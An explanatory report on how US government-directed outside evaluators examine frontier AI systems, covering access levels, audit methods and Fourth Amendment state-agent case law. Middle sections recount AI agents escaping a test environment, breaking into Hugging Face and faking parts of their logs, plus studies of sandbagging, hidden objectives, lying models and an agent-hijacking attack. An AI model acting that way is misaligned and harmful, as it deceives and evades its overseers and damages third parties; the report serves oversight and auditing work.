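# Government-Directed Third-Party Access to AI Systems for Evaluation and Monitoring

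## Who examines AI systems for governments

Governments often rely on people who are not officials to find out what an advanced AI system can do or has already done. These people may work for a research nonprofit or an auditing firm, or they may be the developer's own engineers. Most of the evidence is on the developer's computers, and few people outside the industry know how to interpret it. In the United States, this raises a legal question, because the constitutional limits on searches apply to the government and those acting for it, and it is often unclear whether an outside evaluator is acting for the government. Few courts have ruled on AI evaluations, so much of the law comes by analogy from older cases about searches of desks, parcels and business premises.

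### What an examiner can ask to see

An AI system is built around a model, a very large mathematical function that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data and gradually adjusts billions of numbers inside it until its outputs improve. These numbers, which nobody writes by hand, are the model weights, and anyone who has a copy of them can run the model. The most capable systems are called "frontier" systems. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to general-purpose models and systems no more than a year behind the best.

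Outputs are the easiest to examine. An evaluator asks the model for help with a cyberattack, for example, and records the reply. Many models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, and this chain-of-thought can contain a plan that the final answer leaves out. Activations are the internal values a model computes while it processes an input, so they change with every input while the weights stay fixed. Researchers study them for signs of what the model represents at that moment, such as whether it represents a statement as false.

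Evaluators use three labels to describe their level of access to an AI system. Black-box access covers outputs only, grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access extends to weights and activations. The boundaries between these labels vary by source. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, treat a model's written reasoning as sometimes included in black-box access, whereas Brundage and colleagues classify it as grey-box. A contract that promised only "grey-box access" would therefore leave a lot open to dispute.

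Much of the useful evidence is outside the model. Source code includes the programs that train, run and monitor it. Training records show which data the developer used, how much computing power each run consumed and what changed between versions. Brundage and colleagues also list board minutes, approval emails and interviews with staff among the things an auditor might want.

User logs record people's conversations with a model. Operational logs record the actions of the developer's own systems, staff and internal agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, such as writing and running code. If one of those agents connected to an outside server, an operational log should show it. User logs raise privacy concerns for people who have no part in a dispute between a developer and a regulator, so companies guard them. Anthropic kept customer data off limits when it gave six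 employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to its internal systems in October 2026, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

Until recently, most outsiders had very little access to AI systems. Charnock and colleagues found in January 2026 that evaluators usually had only days with a model; Apollo Research, a private evaluator, and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. A few outsiders now see much more. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to show four outside groups material that included source code, training data and saved copies of models from different points in training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

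### Five kinds of examiner

**Government testers** are officials who test the model themselves. The main US body is CAISSI, a Commerce Department unit that was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025 and then CAISI until autumn 2026. CAISI announced in May 2026 that it had completed more than 40 evaluations under voluntary agreements with developers, including some of unreleased models. Developers often provided versions with safeguards reduced or removed, because a refusal reveals little about whether the model could have fulfilled a dangerous request.

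OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how US CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. The testers had early access to the product and later attacked the released version. They found two security flaws that they at first thought were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an intruder control the computer systems that the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

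**Contractors hired by an agency** fill large gaps in the government's own staff. CAISI had fewer than 200 people in May 2026, while developers had tens of thousands of researchers, according to The Next Web's *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. A hiring agency sets the contractor's questions, pays for the work, and receives the results. Published examples in AI are scarce. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) mentions one that comes fairly close, CAISI's work with the nonprofit OpenMined. That work aimed to develop methods for evaluating AI systems while keeping data confidential, rather than to have OpenMined evaluate a particular company's systems.

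**Auditors required by law** are familiar from finance, where a public company must hire and pay an outside firm to check its accounts. This arrangement can leave auditors dependent on their clients. As a warning, Brundage and colleagues cite the energy company Enron, which before its collapse was paying its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for audit work and $27 million for consulting. In AI, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points to recent laws in New York City, California and the European Union as part of a movement to require audits and related assessments. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress, would go further and license private auditors to assess the largest developers.

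**Assessors invited by the company** are brought in because the developer wants their assessment or wants the public to know about it. Some, known as embedded assessors, have continuing access much like an employee's. Reuters reports that experts worry about the assessors' independence because the company chooses them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models.

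Assessors often have some freedom to choose their methods. OpenAI describes its outside testing as open-ended work in which teams apply their own techniques to early versions of a model. Companies tend to have more control over what is published. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies shared their most capable internal models, the models' raw written reasoning and other non-public facts. METR wrote a private report for each company, and released the public version only after the companies had approved which non-public facts it could disclose. Officials who had no separate arrangement with METR or the companies would have seen only the redacted public version.

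**The company's own staff** have the widest access and usually know the model best. A government can also use them as inspectors. The US Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees act as its representatives in certifying aircraft, and by the time of the 737 MAX, Boeing was certifying 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees acting for the agency reported undue pressure from management, and 29% feared consequences if they raised safety concerns. Brundage and colleagues take this as a reason to insist on independent auditors. The case also matters legally because it shows that a company's employee can carry out inspections for the government.

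The table gives the usual arrangement for each. Individual contracts and statutes depart from it.

| Examiner | Who chooses | Who pays | Who sets the questions | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government testers | The government | The government | The agency, within what the developer has agreed to or the law allows | The agency, and often the developer |
| Contractors hired by an agency | The agency | The agency | The agency, through the contract | The agency |
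| Auditors that a statute requires | Usually the company, sometimes from a licensed pool | Usually the company | The statute and professional standards | The company, and any regulator that the statute names |
| Assessors invited by the company | The company | Varies; METR takes no fee | The company and the assessor, by agreement | The company, then the public after any redactions |
| The company's own staff | The company | The company | The company, or a regulator that delegates work to them | Management, and a regulator where the law requires a report |

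An organisation can move from one row to another without changing how it works. METR's six people at Anthropic are invited assessors. If an agency hired the same six to answer the agency's questions in the same offices, they would be contractors, and Anthropic might have constitutional objections to their presence that it does not have now.

### Three legal starting points

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, but it restrains only governments and those acting for them. In *Burdeau v. McDowell* (1921), private individuals had wrongfully searched a man's office desk and papers and given incriminating documents to federal prosecutors. The Supreme Court held that the government could keep the documents and use them against him because no official had taken part in the search or known of it. In a training discussion from FLETC, the federal centre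 that trains law-enforcement officers, an instructor explains that the Amendment does not apply to a delivery company's employee who opens a package in a private capacity. If a government agent asked the employee to open it, the employee becomes a government agent too, because officials cannot get around the Amendment by asking someone else to do what they may not do themselves. A private person or body is a state agent when the government directed, required or strongly encouraged its search, and the law then treats that search as the government's own.

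Under the Fourth Amendment, a search by the government or its agent must be reasonable. A search is a government intrusion on property, or on a reasonable expectation of privacy, to obtain information. Arenella's *Fourth Amendment* points out that the Amendment's text does not settle which ways of gathering information count as searches, so courts have had to decide. A reasonable search often requires a warrant, a judge's order based on probable cause that specifies the place to be searched and the things to be seized. EBSCO's *Fourth Amendment* traces this requirement to colonial experience with general warrants and writs of assistance, which gave officers sweeping powers to search. Consent is one exception, and it probably covers most government testing of AI models today, since developers have agreed to the testing. Courts also apply different rules to administrative searches, which are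 inspections made to enforce a regulatory scheme rather than to gather evidence of a crime.

An agency also needs statutory authority to compel a company to do anything. Without it, the company may decline the agency's requests. According to The Next Web, CAISI had no statutory authority, subpoena power or means of forcing disclosure in May 2026, and a developer that found dangerous capabilities in its own model could lawfully have released it untested. In June, the House Science Committee advanced a bill to write CAISI into law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The testing framework that the White House completed in August, after a June executive order, is also voluntary, and officials had not published it, according to Wang (2026) in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*.

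When a statute gives an agency power to demand information, the agency usually uses an administrative subpoena, an order to produce records or testimony that a court can enforce or set aside. Precompliance review means that a company can take its objections to a neutral decision-maker before anyone punishes it for refusing. Even if Congress explicitly authorised an inspection, a court could still find it unreasonable under the Fourth Amendment.

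### An example to try the rules on

Suppose a federal agency is worried about a developer's unreleased model. It asks an outside evaluator to go to the developer's offices, examine the model's activations while it answers test questions, read thirty days of logs, and report back to the agency. Some of the logs contain users' conversations with the developer's existing products, and others record what the developer's internal AI agents did on its network. How the law applies may depend on whether the developer agreed freely, whether a statute backs the request, who is paying, and how closely the agency told the evaluator what to look for.

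A similar case occurred in 2026, but without a government agency. Autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Goyal and colleagues recount that the only outside investigation consisted of three researchers who spent six days at OpenAI's offices with seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved in the breach, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. ITPro reports that OpenAI counts the investigation as part of its own work with outside evaluators, which makes the three researchers invited assessors, whereas in the invented case the request comes from a government.

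## Kinds of access to a model and what each can show

In the invented case, a federal agency wants to see activations and thirty days of logs. The developer's lawyers would probably ask why a set of test questions would not be enough. The answer could matter legally, because limits on inspections often depend on what the inspector needs. A statute may entitle an inspector to whatever is "reasonably necessary" for the job, and European courts check that a demand is proportionate, meaning that it goes no further than its purpose requires. The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but Charnock and colleagues point out that it does not specify what this means in practice. Similar disputes could arise over the access that licensed auditors would get under the FRONTIER Act. To settle them, a court or regulator would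 need to know what activations reveal that outputs do not, which for some questions is very little.

### Three levels of access

Charnock and colleagues separately consider what evaluators can do with the model, what the company tells them about it, and how long they have. They then define three access levels, each including everything in the level below.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
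| The model | Outputs and raw written reasoning; saved copies from different points in training; versions without training to refuse; the option to switch off safety filters | Fine-tuning, which is further training on the evaluator's own examples; control over how the model picks each word; the probability it gave each word; the filters' responses | All activations; gradients, which show how changing each internal number would change the output; fine-tuning towards goals the evaluator defines; direct access to the filters |
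| Information | Sensitive topics in the training data; the model's standing instructions and tools; how the safeguards work and perform; brief statements about the company's own tests | Settings used in the released product; a detailed account of how the company ran its tests | A breakdown of the training data; full test reports and transcripts; the filters' thresholds; rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

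With AL1, an evaluator could find out whether a model gives useful help with a cyberattack once it no longer refuses. The evaluator could not rule out a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour, because nobody can try every possible input and black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors.

AL2 would let the evaluator fine-tune the model on examples of attacks and measure how much it improves, which gives a firmer estimate of its maximum capability. If the model output a denial that it had certain information, the evaluator would need AL3 to check its activations for signs of that information. Even AL3 does not include operational logs, so the agency in the invented case would have to request them separately to see what the developer's internal agents did on its network last month.

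Charnock and colleagues match the access levels to three standards in the EU Code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. This is their own interpretation, and they accept that others could read the Code differently. The Code treats 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations, but evaluators usually got far less time. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator appeared to have tried white-box access on a closed model.

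More information can also make a finding firmer. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) says that deep access in its study of several companies let it set a limit on the risk without the caveats that earlier projects needed. METR was writing for its supporters and has an interest in deeper access, but the claim is plausible because evaluators who have seen a company's internal evidence need to make fewer assumptions.

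### How far queries can replace access

Charnock and colleagues doubt that the alternatives developers might prefer to offer, such as more test queries, can generally replace access to a model's internals. They think a backdoor could be very hard to find from outputs, even for an evaluator with all the training data.

Goyal and colleagues measured some of these trade-offs. For each of three audit tasks, they trained a small neural network, called a probe, to do the auditor's job. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could see, how many queries it could use, and how large it was, using size as a proxy for the auditor's computing power. Neural networks compute in layers, each passing its activations to the next, and the researchers revealed the hidden layers one at a time, starting with the one nearest the output. They ran each combination 64 times.

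| Task | Models audited | Access, from least to most | Data | Probe size, in parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a fairness gap | 1,650 small classifiers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect substituted responses | 1,500 small classifiers | Prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 500 to 100,000 |
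| Detect lies | Four language models: Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B and Qwen 72B | Reply text, word probabilities, hidden layers at six depths | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

A fairness gap is the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups of people. Seeing inside the model cut the average error in estimating this gap by only 0.01 to 0.03. Larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more queries cut it by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. The gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so an auditor who collects enough of them already has the necessary information.

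In the substitution task, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. The substitutes reversed the prediction but still looked plausible. Probes that saw only predictions did no better than chance, however many queries they had. Access to the raw score raised the probes' average AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, by 0.08. The hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06 and the layer nearest the input added 0.05, while the middle layer added almost nothing. Together these gains bring the average to only about 0.69. With this added access, extra queries helped up to about 100 per model.

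To test lie detection, the researchers used transcripts from Liars' Bench, a public dataset. Each language model judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A wrong answer under those instructions counted as a lie if the model answered correctly without them. The probes' input excluded the instructions. With 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, the probes averaged 0.90. With one hidden layer, they averaged 0.92 on 100 transcripts and 0.98 on 3,000. Each further layer added 0.01 or less on average, and with 3,000 transcripts a probe 25 times as large gained at most 0.035. Reply text alone gave 0.91 for Gemma but 0.78 for Mistral, the only model that kept gaining from deeper layers.

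The probes did much worse on types of lie they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, they averaged 0.99 on the type they had trained on and 0.67 on other types, such as a model denying that it knew something because the user had stated a harmful purpose. On one type, the probes for Llama and Mistral performed close to chance. More training data often made performance on the other types slightly worse, perhaps because the probes had learned the peculiarities of a single kind of lie.

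On this evidence, an agency would struggle to justify demanding activations to measure discrimination, but it would have a good case if it suspected a developer of faking a model's responses. An agency looking for lies by the model might need activations from only one layer, which is a much narrower demand than asking for the weights.

The study is still a weak basis for deciding what a real audit needs. The small classifiers took five numbers as input, and a frontier model may behave differently. The lie-detection task used large language models, but it covered only one kind of audit and used benchmark data. The researchers trained all the probes on examples they had already labelled, whereas an auditor examining an unreleased model might have no known lies to train on. Better probes might also reveal more with the same access. Goyal and colleagues did not test access to weights, training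 data or logs, which developers and agencies are most likely to fight over.

### Looking for hidden behaviour

*Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argued for white-box audits before much of the evidence for them existed. According to *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), it made a strong case but gave no concrete method. The later paper provides one, which tests a model by altering its activations and observing how its predictions change. This method often revealed substantial bias where a conventional black-box test had found little. A different black-box test then confirmed the bias, which suggests that black-box testing with better questions could also have exposed it.

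Activations can also contain information that a model withholds. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes a model that refused to admit knowing a user's gender, while its internals showed strong signals for "female". The paper's examples were chosen for clarity, so they do not show how often an auditor would succeed. Goyal and colleagues describe a 2025 exercise in which a team with a model's weights and training data found its hidden objective, but a team limited to ordinary queries did not. Because the successful team had both the weights and the data, it is hard to know how much the weights contributed.

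Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) got less encouraging results for white-box tools in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and then trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model with various sets of tools and made ten guesses at the behaviour. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat. The three best tools, all black-box, raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. All three used a second model to write many varied prompts, and one also supplied the opening words of the audited model's reply. White-box tools raised success slightly on some of the easier models, from 40.2% to 46.9%, but one that pushed activations towards honesty cut overall success to 22.3%.

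Part of the problem was the investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that sometimes underused its tools or failed to tell evidence from noise. A human expert or a stronger model might learn more from the same internals. Developers could still cite *AuditBench* as a reason to start with black-box access. An agency that agreed should check exactly what that access includes, because an ordinary chat window does not let users write the start of the model's reply.

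For some questions, permission to train the model is the most useful kind of access. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied models that hide their abilities during tests. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform unless the input contained a password. A second team, the auditors, tried to identify which ones were underperforming. The auditors misjudged most of the models, both before and after they were allowed to train them. Black-box tests failed against models that imitated a weaker model. Activation probes did better but wrongly flagged harmless quirks, such as frequent use of double negatives.

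Fine-tuning worked best. Training on a single correct example of the test task restored the full performance of every model that had been made to underperform. It sometimes improved the harmless models too, so it was better at overcoming concealment than at proving it. The models had a simple password lock, and real concealment could be harder to overcome. Still, AL2 access is enough for fine-tuning, so an agency that only wanted to know what a model can do might not need AL3.

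### The Hugging Face investigation

The outside investigation of OpenAI's agents relied mostly on logs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) names the three researchers as Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another nonprofit. Their six days at OpenAI's offices were spread over three visits in July and August 2026. The seven agreed questions were:

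- which models took part, and what they were for
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did, and in what order
- how they reasoned
- whether they tried to conceal their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the test they were taking had contributed to their behaviour, a question that OpenAI added

The scope did not include how the behaviour arose in training, how effective OpenAI's safeguards were, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

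The investigators could not query the main model. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and that its own researchers could not query it either. The investigators also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to request data. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After they reported that this set was incomplete, OpenAI ran a broader search, which brought the total to about 1,300. They also had more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had improvised, and they spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

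This was enough to reconstruct much of what had happened. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, and estimated that their records covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board in the main week.

In about 7% of the logged transcripts, agents had faked part of the record of what their commands did. The researchers found only fakes that were small tests, but could not rule out subtler ones. Many transcripts were also so long that the researchers had to leave most of the reading to AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* quotes Wijk calling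 the AI analysis "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning.

OpenAI used its right to redact the report to limit direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, down from more than a hundred in the private version. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise. METR stands by its findings, but acknowledges that its worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some drafting and redaction decisions. The Indian Express wrote that OpenAI had dictated the terms and confined the inquiry to a single week. The formal period ran from June 26 to July 13, but virtually all the transcripts came from the last week.

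According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR thinks investigators should be able to run all the models involved, reproduce the behaviour in similar situations, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. A log can show what an agent did in July, but someone has to run the model again to find out what it would have done with a different target or more time.

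### Limiting what an evaluator can take away

Developers have good reasons to resist deep access. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards, and the company could not get the copy back. Lesser forms of access can leak secrets too. Charnock and colleagues warn that outsiders can work out details of a model's size and structure from the probabilities it assigns to words. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people used ordinary queries to extract training data or build imitations of the model. Evaluators who work with several companies could also pass on know-how unintentionally.

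An evaluator can become a target because of the sensitive data it holds. METR (2026) sorts its data into four tiers of sensitivity. The upper two include credentials for models without their usual safeguards, companies' training methods and release dates, and details of internal incidents. Trade secret law may offer a remedy after a leak, but a competitor that has seen the information will still know it.

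One response is to be more selective about who gets deep access. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes in areas such as aviation, finance and nuclear security. They recommended that public bodies participate directly in grey-box and white-box tests, partly because the information is so sensitive, and suggested that private auditors under public oversight might handle black-box tests more efficiently. Their case studies describe how industries divide the work but do not measure which division works best. They also estimated that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public employees to do this work. In the United States, using government officials as examiners would remove any doubt about whether the Fourth Amendment applies to them.

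Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage most of the security risks by controlling how evaluators work. The weights can stay on the developer's servers while evaluators request activations or other measurements through an interface. This makes theft harder, but evaluators can take only the measurements the interface offers, and they have to trust that the results come from the right model. Goyal and colleagues' substitution task shows that it can be hard to check from outside which model produced the results.

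A developer can also run the evaluator's code beside the model. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) describes a small example. The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, wrote short programs that could obtain a medical model's predictions but could not reach its weights, its files or the network. Each run was limited to 60 seconds and 20,000 characters of output. The paper describes the tool as a guard, not a security boundary, so the developer of a frontier model would want something stronger. Restrictions like these also rule out tests that need outside software or long computations.

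On-premises review lets people see sensitive material without taking it away. Companies in other industries use escorts, staff screening, document rooms and accounts that expire automatically. The drawback is usually limited time. At OpenAI, the investigators could not repeat some of their earlier experiments on the fuller set of transcripts during their last visit, so parts of their report are based on the smaller set.

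Secure enclaves are protected areas of a computer that can process data without revealing it to the computer's owner. In principle, a developer could load its weights and an evaluator could load its tests, and neither would see the other's material. Charnock and colleagues judged in January 2026 that such tools still needed to become easier to operate and more efficient on large computations. Enclaves also required everyone involved to be online at the same time. Enclaves seem best suited to tests that the evaluator can specify in advance, and less suited to investigations in which each question depends on the previous result.

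Developers can filter logs before handing them over, which protects users' privacy and may help the company comply with privacy law. But a filter can also remove evidence the evaluator needs. OpenAI's first search looked for known signs of intrusion, so it could easily have missed an agent that did something unexpected. In the invented case, the developer might remove users' conversations and supply only the operational logs. Those logs would be enough for an agency that wanted to know what the internal agents had done, but an agency that suspected users of getting help with cyberattacks would need the conversations. The evaluator could reduce the problem by choosing the search terms and checking the results against a random sample of the unfiltered logs, though someone would have to read a few private conversations.

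## When a private evaluator or a lab employee becomes an agent of the state

The evaluator in the hypothetical case works for a private organisation but acts at a federal agency's request. If the law treats the evaluator as a state agent, the developer can use the Fourth Amendment to resist or narrow the examination. Otherwise, the developer has to rely on its contract with the evaluator and on ordinary law, such as trespass and trade secret law. The closest precedents on who counts as a state agent concern railway workers, parcels and email attachments.

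### The Supreme Court's test

In *Burdeau v. McDowell*, prosecutors could use papers that private individuals had wrongfully taken, because no official was involved. *Coolidge v. New Hampshire* (1971) was harder because the police did ask for help. While a murder suspect was at the police station, two officers visited his wife and asked whether he owned any guns and what he had been wearing on the night of the killing. She fetched four guns and some clothes and offered them to the officers. The Supreme Court considered whether, in light of all the circumstances, she had acted as an "instrument" or agent of the state, and decided that she had not because the officers had neither coerced nor directed her. An agency can therefore ask an evaluator a question without automatically becoming responsible for how the evaluator found the answer.

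The leading case is *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989). The Federal Railroad Administration had issued rules on drug and alcohol testing after finding that impaired crews had contributed to serious accidents. Subpart C of the rules required railroads to take blood and urine samples after major accidents. Subpart D allowed railroads to test breath or urine after events such as speeding or missing a signal, but did not require it. Railway unions sued to block both.

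According to vLex's summary of *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives Association*, a railroad that conducts the compulsory tests under Subpart C acts under government compulsion and so counts as the government's instrument or agent. The government argued that the optional tests were private because each railroad could choose whether to conduct them. The Court disagreed because of the rules surrounding that choice. They overrode state laws and union agreements that might have prevented testing, and they gave the agency a right to receive some of the samples and results. A railroad could not bargain away its power to test, and a worker who refused a test had to leave safety-sensitive work. The Court concluded that the government had made plain its strong preference for testing and its wish to share the results, which was enough encouragement and participation for the Fourth Amendment to apply.

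A rule that counted only compulsory searches would have been easy to evade. An agency could have removed every legal obstacle to a search, arranged to receive the results, and then disclaimed responsibility because the company formally had a choice. But the Court did not rank the features it relied on or explain how many of them would be enough. If a statute gave an agency the right to see every evaluator's report but left developers free to refuse the evaluation, lawyers on both sides could cite *Skinner*.

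The unions won on this point but lost the case. According to FindLaw, the appeals court had required railroads to have some reason to suspect a particular worker before testing, because the tests could detect drugs taken weeks earlier and so revealed more than whether the worker was impaired at the time. A developer might make a similar complaint about thirty days of logs collected to explain one incident. The Supreme Court nevertheless found the tests reasonable without a warrant or individual suspicion, given the danger to the public and the close regulation of the workers' industry. If an evaluator is a state agent, its search must be reasonable, a standard that many searches meet.

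Courts still rely on *Skinner*'s wording. Go Syfert's citation database entry, *Skinner v. Ry. Labor Executives' Assn.*, lists a 2026 decision in which a federal court in Connecticut quotes *Skinner*'s general rule on private searches.

### What the government knew and what the searcher wanted

Lower courts have reduced "all the circumstances" to two questions: whether the government knew of the search and encouraged it or went along with it, and whether the private party meant to help the government or to serve its own ends. The usual citation is *United States v. Walther* (1981), from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. In *Walther*, an airline employee opened a passenger's case because he suspected it contained drugs. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) had paid him for earlier tips, and he expected a reward for this one. The DEA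 had not told him to open that case, but the court still treated him as an agent of the government because the DEA had encouraged him to make this kind of search.

Cases are harder when a search serves both private and government purposes. In *United States v. Cleaveland* (1994), an electricity company inspected a customer's meter while police waited nearby, hoping to use the results to get a warrant. The Ninth Circuit held that the search was private because the company had its own legitimate reason for it, recovering money for stolen power. The Sixth Circuit has asked whether the private party's purpose was entirely independent of the government's. In *United States v. Hardin* (2008), it found that an apartment manager was a government agent when officers had him enter an apartment to see whether a wanted man was inside. The First Circuit weighs the government's role, its control over the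 search and the private party's main aim, without treating any of them as decisive.

An AI evaluator will nearly always have mixed motives, since its staff may want to publish research, build a reputation and help officials prevent a disaster. Under the approach in *Cleaveland*, a sincere research purpose might keep the evaluation private even if an agency was waiting for the results. A court that required a purpose completely independent of the government's would be harder to convince. The hypothetical evaluator would struggle to show that it acted privately under either approach, because the agency chose the task and the evaluator would not otherwise have been in the building.

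Many of these decisions refer to a wish to help "law enforcement" because most of them come from criminal cases. A court would probably ask whether the evaluator was helping the government with its task, even if that task was not law enforcement. An agency could argue that an evaluator helping it study a model's safety has no law enforcement purpose, but the argument is weak. The railway tests in *Skinner* were a safety measure, and the Supreme Court has applied the Fourth Amendment to ordinary building inspectors since *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967).

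### Parcels, email and the limits of a private search

When someone finds material privately and gives it to an agency, *United States v. Jacobsen* (1984) limits what officials can do next. Employees of a delivery company opened a damaged parcel, found bags of white powder inside a tube, and called federal agents. An agent took the bags out again and tested a little of the powder. The Supreme Court held that looking again at what the employees had already seen was not a new search, because it revealed nothing more. It said any further intrusion should be judged by how far it went beyond the private search. The chemical test was also lawful because it could show only whether the powder was cocaine, and nobody has a legitimate privacy interest in possessing cocaine.

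Email providers' scanning for images of child sexual abuse is the closest digital parallel to AI evaluation. Their software calculates a hash, a short string of characters derived from a file, and compares it with the hashes of known illegal images. A match is very strong evidence that the files are the same. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software flagged one of four images attached to an email. No one at AOL opened the email before the company sent it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a nonprofit that receives such reports. An analyst there opened the email and all four attachments.

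The Tenth Circuit, in an opinion by then-Judge Neil Gorsuch, held that the centre was a government body for Fourth Amendment purposes. Federal law required providers to report to it, required it to pass reports to the police, and let it handle images that others could not legally possess. The court added that the centre would be the government's agent even if it were private, because Congress knew of its searches and it carried them out to help law enforcement. The centre's analyst had also gone beyond AOL's search by opening the email itself and three images that AOL's software had not flagged. A nonprofit can therefore be subject to the Fourth Amendment despite its legal form, which could matter for the licensed auditors that the FRONTIER Act would create. Other courts have often avoided ruling on the centre's status by deciding that it saw no more than the provider had.

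Courts have usually treated providers as private actors. Federal law requires providers to report abuse images they know about, but not to look for them. In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), the Ninth Circuit held that Yahoo and Facebook had not acted as the government's agents when they investigated a user, even though they reported him and communicated with investigators. The companies had business reasons to keep abuse off their services, and their duty to report it did not require them to search for it. By the same reasoning, a law requiring AI developers to report serious incidents would not turn all their internal monitoring into government searches. A law specifying which logs they must read would much more closely resemble the regulations in *Skinner*.

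Appeals courts disagree about whether police may open a file without a warrant when a company has flagged it through a hash match but no employee has opened it. The Fifth Circuit in *United States v. Reddick* (2018) and the Sixth in *United States v. Miller* (2020) allowed it. In *Miller*, someone at Google had viewed an identical image before the company added its hash to the list, so the court thought the detective was virtually certain of what he would find. The Ninth Circuit in *United States v. Wilson* (2021) and the Second in *United States v. Maher* (2024) held that opening the file revealed more than the match had and so went beyond the private search.

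The disagreement could matter a great deal for AI logs. METR's investigators at OpenAI relied on AI agents to read most of the transcripts. If an evaluator gave an agency a folder of conversations that an AI tool had labelled "attempted cyberattack" and no person had read, an official might need a warrant or consent under *Wilson* and *Maher* to open them. The agency might not be able to rely on *Miller* either, because the tool's label is a judgement about a conversation nobody has seen before, and such tools make mistakes. The agency would be in a stronger position if the evaluator had read the conversations first.

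### Two neighbouring ideas

"State action" is the broader legal question of when a private party's conduct counts as the government's under any part of the Constitution. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), patients complained that private nursing homes had moved them to cheaper care without a fair hearing. The state licensed and heavily regulated the homes and paid most of the patients' bills. The Supreme Court still held that the transfers were not state action, because they rested on the judgement of doctors and administrators. A state is normally responsible for a private decision only if it compelled the decision or encouraged it so strongly that the choice was really the state's.

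*Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019) concerned a nonprofit that New York City had chosen to run public-access television channels. Two producers said the nonprofit had punished them for a film criticising it. The Supreme Court held, five to four, that the nonprofit was not a state actor bound by the First Amendment, because governments have not traditionally been the only ones to run such channels. The Court also recognised that a private party can become a state actor when the government compels it to take a particular action or acts jointly with it.

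These cases overlap with the state agent test, and *Miller* used some of their reasoning in deciding whether Google had acted for the government. But *Skinner* focuses on who was behind a particular search, and encouragement short of compulsion may count as government involvement. Under *Blum*, public money and heavy regulation would not be enough to make a developer's evaluator a state actor. An evaluator could also be a state agent for one search it carries out for an agency and a private body in the rest of its work.

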